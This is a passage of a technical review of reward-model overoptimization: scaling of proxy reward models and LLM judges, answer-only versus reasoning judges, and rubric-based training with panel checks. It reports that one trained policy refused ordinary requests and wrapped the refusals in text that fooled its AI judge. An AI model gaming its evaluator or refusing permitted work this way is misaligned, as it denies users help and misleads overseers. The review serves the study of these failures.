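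Peak gain grew slowly with the amount of preference data, *M*. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with clean labels and best-of-*n*, a curve based on √log *M* fit the peak gain better (R² = 0.992) than a curve based on √*M* (0.803) or a straight line in *M* (0.571). With noisy labels, the √log *M* curve fit slightly less well (0.951).

The fit also got slightly looser as the proxies grew. With clean labels and best-of-*n*, R² was 0.992 for the smallest proxy, 0.989 for the middle one and 0.972 for the largest. Under exponential tilting, the straight line's R² fell from 0.564 for the smallest proxy to 0.476 for the largest. The larger proxies may have got more of their improvement from the first few thousand comparisons and then flattened sooner, but this is only a guess because each fit has just ten data points.

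These numbers show the shape of each proxy's curve, not its height. Aouad and colleagues plot the peak gains for each proxy size but report numbers only for the quality of the fits. A 4-billion-parameter proxy could have gained much more than a 0.6-billion-parameter one, or hardly any more, with the same R². So the reported numbers do not show how much a larger reward model helps when the amount of data is fixed.

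### How much more data buys

The evidence for √log *M* over plain log *M* is weak. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, log *M* reached 0.990, and with noisy labels it was slightly ahead, at 0.954 to 0.951. Statistical tests favoured √log *M* for the two larger proxies with clean labels. But the two forms are almost the same curve between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, where a plot of √log *M* against log *M* departs from a straight line by only about 4% of its total rise.

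For most purposes, the choice between √log *M* and log *M* makes little difference. Suppose a developer went from 300,000 comparisons to a billion, which is more than 3,000 times the data. This would add about as much gain as the step from 600 to 300,000 did under √log *M*, and about 30% more than that step under log *M*.

In the simplest form of the law, *p* is 1 and the gain is proportional to √(log *M*), so a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the attainable gain by about 40%. The experiment does not confirm that figure, because the fitted curves have the form *a* + *b*√(log *M*), and the constant *a* can make the relative increase larger or smaller.

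The experiment cannot have had a *p* of 1. If it had, the KL budget of at most 8 nats would have become the tighter limit at about 1,500 comparisons, and the gain would have levelled off there. Data would remain the tighter limit all the way to 300,000 comparisons only if *p* were about 0.005 or less. At 0.005, the ceiling doubles from 2.0σ to 4.0σ over the same range.

### Where the size of the reward model comes back in

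The theory and the experiment also differ in a way that matters for reward model size. The theory treats rewards as independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair. In the experiment, each training response appeared in only one pair, and every test used new responses to new prompts, on which the theory, taken literally, predicts no gain. Even for a training response, knowing that it beat another puts its expected reward only 0.56σ above average, however many other pairs there are. The gains in the experiment must therefore come from generalization, with the proxies applying what they learned from one response to others like it.

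Aouad and colleagues treat *p* as a rough stand-in for generalization. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a related model that could make this more precise. The paper also starts with independent rewards, but then extends the model to outcomes in known groups, where every outcome in a group has the same reward. The same change works in the counting argument above, where *M* comparisons then cover at most 2*M* groups and *p* becomes the share of groups that contain a response relevant to the prompt.

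A larger reward model might recognise similarities between responses that a smaller one misses, which would in effect raise *p*. This could help a good deal, but *p* cannot exceed 1. With 300,000 comparisons, raising *p* from 0.005 to 1 would lift the data ceiling from 4.0σ to 5.2σ, and a policy would have to move about 13 nats to reach the higher ceiling.

A reward model also has knowledge from its earlier training as a language model, which the bound does not account for. *WorldPM* offers some evidence that this knowledge helps. Wang and colleagues found that, as training data grew, larger reward models kept improving on more of the tests with checkable answers, while smaller ones improved little or not at all on many of them. They also trained reward models on forum votes before training them on 7,000 to 800,000 labels from other sources. The forum votes helped most when those labels were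 scarce.

A reward model can also generalize surprisingly far beyond the topic it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained one model only on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board, and it did about as well on general preference tests as one trained on votes from the whole site. This would be unlikely if the rewards for different topics were independent.

So the bound applies most strongly to preferences that a reward model can learn only from raters. Pretraining may teach it that a sponge is full of holes, but it needs comparisons to learn how much raters dislike long answers. Once it has learned all it can about such preferences from the comparisons, adding parameters cannot remove overoptimization. Any rise in the proxy reward past that point does not come from higher quality. In the extreme case, below a threshold that Gao and colleagues found at about 2,000 comparisons, extra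 parameters hardly helped.

Wang and colleagues suspect that many of the weaknesses that policies exploit come from too little data, because models of every size kept getting better at rejecting flawed answers as the data grew. This is consistent with the slow growth in gain, since a reward model's errors on ordinary pairs can fall quickly while the best attainable response improves slowly. Under a normal distribution, each further step up in quality is much rarer than the last.

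### Which comparisons, and whose

In practice, some comparisons are more useful than others, which the law ignores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on nearly all the popular open preference datasets, both separately and combined. None did as well as a reward model trained on the paper's own curated mixture, and the paper concluded that adding more pairs was not enough on its own.

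Choosing pairs as the labels come in can also help. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy as they collected labels, and used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which pairs to have labeled. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. The bound assumes that the experimenter picks the pairs without knowing any rewards, so it does not apply to this method.

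The number of responses that a set of comparisons can cover depends on how the comparisons are chosen. If they must all be chosen in advance, 300,000 comparisons are enough to fully rank about 770 responses. If each comparison can depend on earlier results and the labels are clean, a knockout tournament with the same number of comparisons finds the best of 300,001. But if gain follows the logarithmic law, even a large saving in labels produces only a modest improvement. With *p* at 1, increasing the data from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises the attainable gain by about 11%.

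Assuming that rewards are normally distributed may make the law's predictions slightly too optimistic. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold rewards for four prompts and found that all four distributions were skewed towards low values, which suggests that outstanding responses were rarer than they would be under a normal distribution.

The experiment also increased the amount of data only by adding prompts. Its smallest training set covered two prompts and its largest 1,000, so some of the benefit may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. A developer who collected more pairs for the same prompts might benefit less from the extra data.

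As in 2022, using a gold model leaves out rater error. With human labels, the ceiling would apply to how much raters approve of the responses, including those they misjudge.

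## Judges from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with and without written reasoning

The reward models in the earlier experiments output a number. Developers now also use judges, which are language models that give their verdict in text. A judge can read two responses and write only "A" or "B", or it can write out its reasoning first. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained both kinds at five sizes and used each judge to train policies. A larger gold judge rated the results. Larger judges produced better policies. Judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test, but they usually produced worse policies than judges that gave only a verdict.

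### How the judges trained the policies

The task was creative writing, where no program can check an answer. The data came from LitBench, a collection of pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt, in which the story with more votes counts as better. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model from Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, fine-tuned on 21,000 of these pairs. It picked the higher-voted story in 79% of the pairs held back for testing. It then relabeled about 22,000 pairs. The proxy judges trained on these labels were also Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

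The answer-only judges learned to imitate the gold judge's verdicts directly. The reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning. For each pair, a reasoning judge wrote eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a verdict. The algorithm then made the chains that ended in the gold judge's choice more likely, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and learned by online direct preference optimization (DPO). The policy writes two stories for a prompt and the judge compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the system discards the pair. Otherwise it adjusts the policy's weights to lower this loss:

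loss = −log σ(β·Δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Δ is the increase in the preferred story's log-probability since training began, minus the increase in the other story's. It starts at zero, and each update on a pair pushes it up by an amount proportional to β·σ(−β·Δ). The σ term is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.27 once β·Δ reaches 1. That happens at a Δ of 50 nats with the study's usual β of 0.02, but at only 10 nats with a β of 0.1. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further, much as a weaker KL penalty would. Ordinary DPO reuses a fixed set of pairs, but the online version keeps drawing new ones from the current policy, so the judge grades whatever the policy has just learned to write.

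The gold judge compared the policy's stories with others for the same prompts every ten training steps, for about 460 steps. Raychev and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and express the Bradley–Terry model in different units. A policy with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of comparisons, and one with a 400-point lead is expected to win 91%.

### Larger judges, better policies

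The table lists the six best combinations of policy and judge. Because a run's best snapshot may have scored well by chance, the table also gives the average score of each run's five best snapshots.

| Policy | Judge | Peak Elo | Average of best five | Step of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B, answer-only | 1488 | 1467 | 420 |
| 4B | 8B, answer-only | 1549 | 1513 | 460 |
| 4B | 14B, answer-only | 1719 | 1630 | 430 |
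| 4B | 8B, reasoning | 1507 | 1488 | 460 |
| 4B | 14B, reasoning | 1451 | 1437 | 440 |
| 8B | 4B, answer-only | 1736 | 1645 | 450 |

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing the 4-billion answer-only judge with the 14-billion one raised the peak score by 231 points. At that gap, the gold judge should prefer the story from the policy trained with the larger judge 79% of the time, or 72% based on the five-snapshot averages. So a policy can benefit from a judge much larger than itself. Among the reasoning judges, though, the 8-billion one did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

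A formula that Raychev and colleagues fitted to all 16 runs gives a gain of about 136 points each time an answer-only judge doubles in size, and 116 for a reasoning judge. The actual gains were less regular. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters added 46 points to the five-snapshot average, and going from 8 to 14 billion, which is less than a doubling, added 117. One run per setting is too few to tell whether the gains were really speeding up.

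Policy size mattered about as much as judge size. With answer-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy paired with a 4-billion judge scored 1645, while a 4-billion policy paired with an 8-billion judge scored 1513. With reasoning judges, the smaller policy with the larger judge did better, 1488 to 1402, so a developer with limited memory could not rely on one rule for dividing it between policy and judge.

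All six runs in the table peaked at step 420 or later, close to where the measurements end. They show that larger judges raised the gold rating within this window, but not how far it would have fallen afterwards. Another set of runs suggests that the gold rating could have gone higher with answer-only judges. In those runs, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002, which loosens the constraint on the policy, raised the peak rating from under 400 to over 1,100.

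### More accurate judges, worse policies

At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judge did on fixed pairs of human-written stories. When the judges were used to train policies, the answer-only judge produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to a 67% win rate. The exception was the smallest policy, at 0.6 billion parameters, which peaked at 1048 with a reasoning judge and 1013 with an answer-only judge.

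Raychev and colleagues tested this reversal by resampling the recorded comparisons, and five of the eight gaps stayed clearly above zero. But resampling doesn't measure how the results would vary if someone repeated the training, and ratings could swing a lot within one run. The policy trained by an off-the-shelf 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge went from 414 to 542 points in ten steps, a jump as large as the average gap. A reversal in seven of the eight settings is harder to attribute to luck, although four of the eight used 4-billion-parameter judges, so a quirk of those judges could affect half the results.

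The runs with reasoning judges also include a clear case of overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, a 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its own 4-billion-parameter judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. That drop implies that the gold judge would prefer the stories from step 320 to those from step 460 about 85% of the time. Across the eight settings, gold ratings fell from their peak to the end of the run by an average of 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with answer-only judges.

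Larger policies peaked sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion policy around step 320, while the two smaller ones peaked near the end of training. Answer-only judges trailed reasoning judges by 35 points with the smallest policy but led by 302 with the largest. More capable policies seem to find a reasoning judge's weaknesses faster. But a larger policy may also change more with each step, and the KL records from these runs are too unreliable to test this. Gao and colleagues could compare policies at equal KL divergence in their 2022 experiment, and they found that policy size made almost no difference to when gold reward peaked.

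Even for a single judge, more training on the fixed pairs did not always lead to a better policy. The team saved a 4-billion reasoning judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300, but the step 250 version trained a better policy than the step 300 version. Each version was again tested in one run, so the result is a reason to test several versions rather than evidence that 79% is the right place to stop.

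### Why accuracy on fixed pairs predicts so little

One reason is that the judge was tested on pairs of stories by Reddit authors, but during training it compares two stories from the same policy, which soon writes in ways that none of those authors did.

The other part is that accuracy weights all mistakes equally, whatever their effect on the policy. If a judge mislabels a pair, the DPO update pushes Δ down with force β·σ(β·Δ) when it should have pushed it up with force β·σ(−β·Δ). The two σ terms add up to one, so the mistake shifts the update by exactly β times the gradient of Δ. The effect therefore depends on which features distinguish the two stories. In an invented example, two judges each mislabel 200 of 1,000 pairs. The first judge's mistakes favor a stock phrase 100 times and count against it 100 times, so they roughly cancel. The second judge's mistakes favor the phrase all 200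 times. Both judges are 80% accurate, but only the second judge's mistakes train the policy to use the phrase.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves, for a simplified policy, that giving outputs the wrong rewards has almost no effect over a given stretch of training if the starting policy is unlikely enough to write them. The same judge can therefore be safe for one policy and harmful for another, and a single accuracy figure cannot capture this difference.

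Kim and colleagues report an extreme example from mathematics. One reward model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 95.1% on the test that pairs human solutions with GPT-4's longer wrong ones. When it picked the best of 64 solutions from a policy, its pick was correct only 26.2% of the time. A reward model with 7 billion parameters scored 66.4% on the same test, yet its picks were correct 52.8% of the time. After GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions at greater length, the smaller model's score dropped to 20.2%, so it had probably been choosing the shorter solution.

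The same data include two InternLM2 reward models, with 7 and 20 billion parameters. They scored almost the same on the test (94.9% and 95.1%), but the smaller one picked better solutions: 46.0% of its picks were correct, against 41.6% for the larger one. After PPO training of a different policy, the larger one was ahead by half a point. More parameters therefore don't guarantee a better reward model, at least when the models' training may have differed in other ways.

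Accuracy seems to predict results better for best-of-*n* than for reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a widely used test of reward models, reports that its scores track best-of-*n* results well. For reinforcement learning, it calls high accuracy necessary but not sufficient. The paper advises developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own setup instead of using the finished model.

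Judges that reason can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter judge with a 32-billion-parameter judge whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three tests. The policy trained with the smaller judge kept improving, while the one trained with the larger judge collapsed even as its reward rose steadily. On one of the tests, 59% of the larger judge's correct verdicts and 40% of the smaller judge's rested on reasons that did not match a reference explanation, such as praising bullet points when the real difference was kindness.

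Training a judge only on its verdicts can make this worse. When Lai and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter judge this way, its accuracy on that test rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Across their judges, accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policy (0.22 to 0.38), while the share of verdicts that were right for the right reason correlated strongly (0.92 to 0.96). These correlations come from a handful of judges, and another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, graded the reasons. Still, Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges on verdicts alone, so the same problem could explain part of their reversal. They raise this possibility but did not test it.

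### The same opening line in 94% of the stories

The gold ratings measure the gold judge's preferences, which are not the same as the quality of the stories. Raychev and colleagues briefly examined the text from two settings. The run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge peaked at 1488 points, the fifth-highest peak in the table, but 94% of its stories at that peak began with the same line. The matching run with a reasoning judge repeated lines less often, though the gold judge rated it lower.

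The gold judge gave this snapshot the highest rating of the run, even though nearly all of its stories opened with the same line. Anyone who read three or four of them in a row would notice the repetition. The prompts all asked for different stories, so the line cannot have been the best opening for nearly all of them.

One explanation is that the gold judge prefers stories with the line. Another is that it can't detect the repetition, because it compares only two stories at a time, both for the same prompt, and a line that thousands of other stories share may look good in one of them. Its training data wouldn't have helped either, since those stories came from many human authors who had little reason to begin the same way. If the second explanation is right, a judge with ten times as many parameters would miss the repetition too, because two stories aren't enough to show it.

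The training loop also makes the habit hard to undo. If 94% of the policy's drafts begin with the line, independently of each other, then both stories have it in 88% of pairs, and only one has it in 11%. Even a judge that tended to pick stories without the line would have few opportunities to discourage it.

Nobody has tested which explanation is right. A simple test would replace the repeated opening line in each story with a new one and have the gold judge compare the two versions. If the judge picked the originals more often, the line would be increasing the reward. If it picked both versions equally often, the repetition would be a side effect of the policy converging on one way of writing, which the ratings don't penalize. Either way, the run's rating overstates the quality of the policy's writing for anyone who reads more than one story.

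Whether an exploit is hidden depends on how many outputs each rater sees, as well as on the rater's skill and time. In this case, a rater would miss the repetition when comparing a single pair of stories but catch it after working through fifty pairs from the same policy. A developer could expose it by showing raters batches of stories or by writing a few lines of code to count repeated openings.

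Raychev and colleagues give the 94% figure only for the smaller judge, so it is unclear whether the 14-billion-parameter judge reduced the repetition. They report that stories became more alike in style with both kinds of judge.

### A second opinion, and what the judges had in common

The team also used a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, to compare stories from policies trained with answer-only judges and policies trained with reasoning judges. It chose the story from the answer-only side in 17 of 40 pairs from the runs with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 from the runs with 14-billion-parameter judges, or 42 of 80 in total. The 95% interval for the total is 42% to 63%, so the comparison does not show which kind of judge is better.

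The second judge's results cast some doubt on the size of the gold judge's preference. The gold ratings put the answer-only policies ahead by 135 and 269 points in these two settings, which would mean about 27 and 33 wins out of 40. The second judge's counts were well below both. Chance may explain some of the difference, since the gold ratings are uncertain, and a noisier judge would come out closer to half in any case. But in the setting with the repeated opening line, the second judge slightly favored the other policies.

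The audit compared answer-only judges with reasoning judges of the same size. It did not compare the policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge to the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge, so the evidence that larger judges train better policies comes only from the gold judge.

The gold judge was an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by imitation, like the answer-only proxies, so it may share some of their mistakes. The 2022 gold model may have had the same problem. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may fall back on the original models' preferences when they score stories unlike their training data, which could lead to shared mistakes. Comparing the gold judge with the untuned model it came from, on human stories and on stories from early and late in training, would test this idea.

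The largest proxy was again close to half the size of the gold judge, so mistakes the two share could also inflate the measured benefit of size, as in 2022. The answer-only and reasoning judges differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, so reinforcement learning on verdicts, rather than the written reasoning, could explain the weaker policies.

### A gold judge from another family

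*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed some of these problems. Its proxy judges were also Qwen3 models, but its gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The tasks were general requests, and the judges scored each response from 0 to 9.

Answer-only judges ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger ones generally raised the peak gold score and postponed its decline, but the gold score had collapsed with every judge by the end of training. By then, most policies were getting the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. The shorter creative-writing runs mostly did not reach this decline. Scale delayed overoptimization for answer-only judges of these sizes but did not remove it, as with the reward models of 2022.

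Some reasoning judges learned from verdicts alone, as in the creative-writing study, and the policies trained with them failed in the same way. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, and their policies earned very high gold scores. Agreement on a fixed test (0 is chance, 100 is perfect) did not predict these results.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's gold score late in training |
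|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, answer-only, with the gold judge's grading criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on verdicts | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitates gold reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitates gold reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Liu and colleagues then read outputs from one of the high-scoring policies. The policy refused ordinary requests and surrounded the refusals with text that misled the gold judge into approving them. They found this strategy throughout the hundred or so outputs they checked by hand. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the strategy did not help.

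If the gold judge stands in for the rater, this is close to displacement. Policies trained against a proxy with its own faults learned to exploit those faults, and the gold judge detected them. When the proxy had learned to reason like the gold judge, the policy learned to exploit what the gold judge itself missed. This change came from the training method rather than model size, but larger reward models raise the same worry because they too may copy their raters more closely. A person would have rejected these refusals at a glance, so they were hidden only from the AI judge.

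Choosing a reference from another family is therefore not enough. The same policy, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test judged by GPT-4.1, which put it ahead of Gemini 2.5. A panel of judges from several families would be harder to mislead only if its members did not share the weakness.

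## Weak and strong judges applying the same rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing what happens to exploits when the judge improves. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained one copy of a policy with a weak judge and another with a strong judge. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the credit each judge had given. The strong judge gave far fewer undeserved credits, though of much the same kinds. But when the three models compared whole medical answers without a checklist, they usually preferred the answers from before training, even when the policy had been trained with the strong judge.

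### A checklist as the reward

The rewards came from rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = Σ wᵢ·vᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and vᵢ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets criteria with weights of 5 and 2 but misses one with a weight of 3 gets 0.7. Checking an answer against a known solution is the special case with a single criterion (*Rubrics as Rewards*, 2025).

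The prompts and rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), a public dataset of automatically generated rubrics. The rubrics are long. A sample of 500 prompts had 12,956 criteria, or about 26 per prompt.

The main policy was the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained by reinforcement learning with 16 answers per prompt. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the open model that Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge. The four main runs paired each judge with each subject, medicine and science. The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which graded with the same rubrics and instructions as the training judges.

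This comparison is between judges of different strength, which is only loosely related to size. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, and the two judges also differ in age and training. Mahmoud and colleagues tested other candidates too, and size did not reliably predict how often they agreed with the panel. On medical criteria, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel 92.1% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 90.4%, but a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters agreed only 61.9% of the time.

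### Measuring the exploitation rate

To separate real improvement from undeserved credit, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated an exploitation rate:

1. Save the policy at regular intervals and have each saved version answer the same 300 prompts.
2. List the criteria that the training judge marks as met for the newer version but did not credit before.
3. Have all three panel judges grade those criteria.
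4. Divide the number that all three reject by the number on the list.

In a hypothetical example, the training judge newly credits 20 criteria between two saved versions. All three panel judges reject 8 of them, and the panel splits on 3 more. The exploitation rate is 8/20, or 40%, because split decisions don't count as exploits. Later in training, the judge newly credits only 10 criteria, and the panel unanimously rejects 6. The rate is now 60%, although the number of new false credits has fallen from 8 to 6. A rising rate therefore means that a smaller share of the apparent progress is real, but exploits may not be arriving faster.

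Some false credits would appear even if the policy never learned to exploit the judges, because the judges also made mistakes on the untrained model's answers. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria on those answers and wrongly rejected 6.8%. The panel's grades suggest that the untrained model met about 30% of the criteria. The judge would credit 30 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 33.5%, and 31% of those credits would be wrong. The table compares this rough baseline with the measured rates.

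| Run | Judge's agreement with panel | False share of credits expected from ordinary mistakes | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | 31% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | 44% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 17% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

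This comparison is approximate because the baseline uses the panel's majority verdict, the exploitation rate requires unanimity, and mistaken credits probably appear and disappear more often than deserved ones. Even so, the strong judge's exploitation rates stayed fairly close to its ordinary error rate, while the weak judge's climbed well above its own. Training seems to have increased exploitation of the weak judge's mistakes, but mostly not the strong judge's.

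The answers improved under both judges, at least as measured by the rubrics. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and ended at 0.36. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

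Mahmoud and colleagues also repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies. The panel gave the larger policies higher rewards, but the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points in all three runs. Exploitation of a weak judge is therefore not limited to 7-billion-parameter policies. The rate is a share, though, so the three policies may have found different numbers of exploits.

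### Fewer false credits, in nearly the same mix

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one. To see whether the remaining ones were different, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe in one sentence which requirement the judge had failed to enforce each time. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three groups:

- **Partial satisfaction.** The criterion asks for two things, or for a list of three, and the answer supplies only some of them.
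- **Implied content.** The answer never makes the required statement or never gives the required reason, but the judge infers it from the rest.
- **Loose matching.** The answer covers the general topic, or a related concept, without the specific point.

*MetaRubric* (2026) has an example of this sort of mistake. A criterion required the model to ask for the patient's location. The answer only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

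The mix of the three groups was nearly the same for both judges, which is some evidence against displacement. Suppose the weak judge gave 700 false credits and the strong judge gave 100. Under displacement, fewer than 100 of the weak judge's false credits, or less than about 14%, could have been hidden, because the strong judge has only 100 of any kind. The hidden share would then have to be much larger for the strong judge. A shift that large would probably have changed the mix, for example by leaving fewer missing list items and more confusions between closely related concepts. A nearly constant mix fits an even reduction better, at least for mistakes that the panel can catch.

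But the groups describe the structure of a mistake, which gives little indication of how easily a person would notice it. GPT-5.4's instructions prohibited any mention of the topic or the medical content, so an answer that leaves out a minor symptom and one that leaves out the advice to call an ambulance both count as partial satisfaction. GPT-5.4 also wrote every description to a fixed template, which may have made the two mixes look more alike than they were. The data therefore don't rule out uneven reduction, and they also wouldn't show a moderate shift towards subtler mistakes within each group.

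### What the panel may have missed

The analysis depends on the panel being right. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel's grades against those of medical and scientific experts, who had graded about 3,200 criteria in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies passes and how well it identifies fails. A perfect score is 100.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
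|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Panel's unanimous rejections | 80.5 | 80.3 |

By the experts' grades, the strong training judge was as good as the panel that checked it, and the weak judge was only about four to six points behind. The gap is much wider by the panel's grades, since the panel disagreed with the weak judge two to three times as often as with the strong one. Expert grades may be noisy enough to keep every judge's score near 80. Or the newer models may read rubrics like one another but unlike the experts, in which case the panel would miss some of the credit the strong judge gives wrongly.

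Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates a conservative lower bound on what people would find. The unanimity rule does make the count conservative, but the panel's unanimous rejections also did not fully match the experts', so some are presumably wrong. The experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and nobody checked the panel against experts on answers from a policy trained to score well with a judge, where shared mistakes would matter most.

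Using models from three companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 400 pairs of responses with known preferences. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors, ρ, averaged 0.56. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth gives

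n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Adding judges of the same sort may not solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges from seven model families did not meaningfully beat its best member. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing frontier models with smaller open ones, whose errors had little in common, but the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier judges.

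Another approach is to plant a known error. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to a judge's score for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. Because they recorded the bonus separately, they could see when the policy began to exploit it, which happened in six of eight settings. This method detects that exploit without a panel, but a bonus for self-praise is much simpler than the mistakes a real judge makes on 26 criteria.

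### A signal for when to stop

A developer usually can't afford a frontier panel throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the self-internalization gap, which compares the policy with itself. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable those same answers are under the policy with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

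If the averages per token are −1.2 and −0.8, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as training teaches the policy to write what it would have written if shown the rubric. If the policy instead learns tricks that satisfy only the judge, the gap should stop closing or widen again.

Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the gap indicated the best version of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and a version 75 steps too early for the 32-billion one. Stopping where the gap indicated would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training judge's reward peaked. The signal therefore worked, although there was little reward to lose in these runs.

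The policy needs to answer well when it sees the rubric, and it did so even before training. When the policy had the rubric, the panel gave its answers 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science, more than any trained version earned without it. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) later turned this difference into a training method. The method trains a model without the rubric to match the word-by-word predictions of a frozen copy that has it. It uses no judge in training, yet gains on rubric tests were about the same as with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. This removes the judge's errors, but the model still learns to satisfy the rubric, including any mistakes in it.

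### Better by the rubric, worse without it

The medical run with the strong judge is the clearest case of a faulty rubric. The panel of three models compared the base model's answers to 500 prompts with its answers after training. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the base model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

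| Dimension, judged without the rubric | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

This reversal comes from a fault in the specification, meaning what the rubric asks for and how the reward adds up the rubric's items. A bad judge can't explain it, because frontier models applying the same rubric also preferred the trained answers. This fault has much the same role here as rater error has in ordinary RLHF.

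Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly reward including content. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the policy's score on the inclusion criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the avoidance criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers that satisfied more of the inclusion criteria tended to make more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The policy seems to have made more errors because it wrote more, and the rubrics barely penalized those errors.

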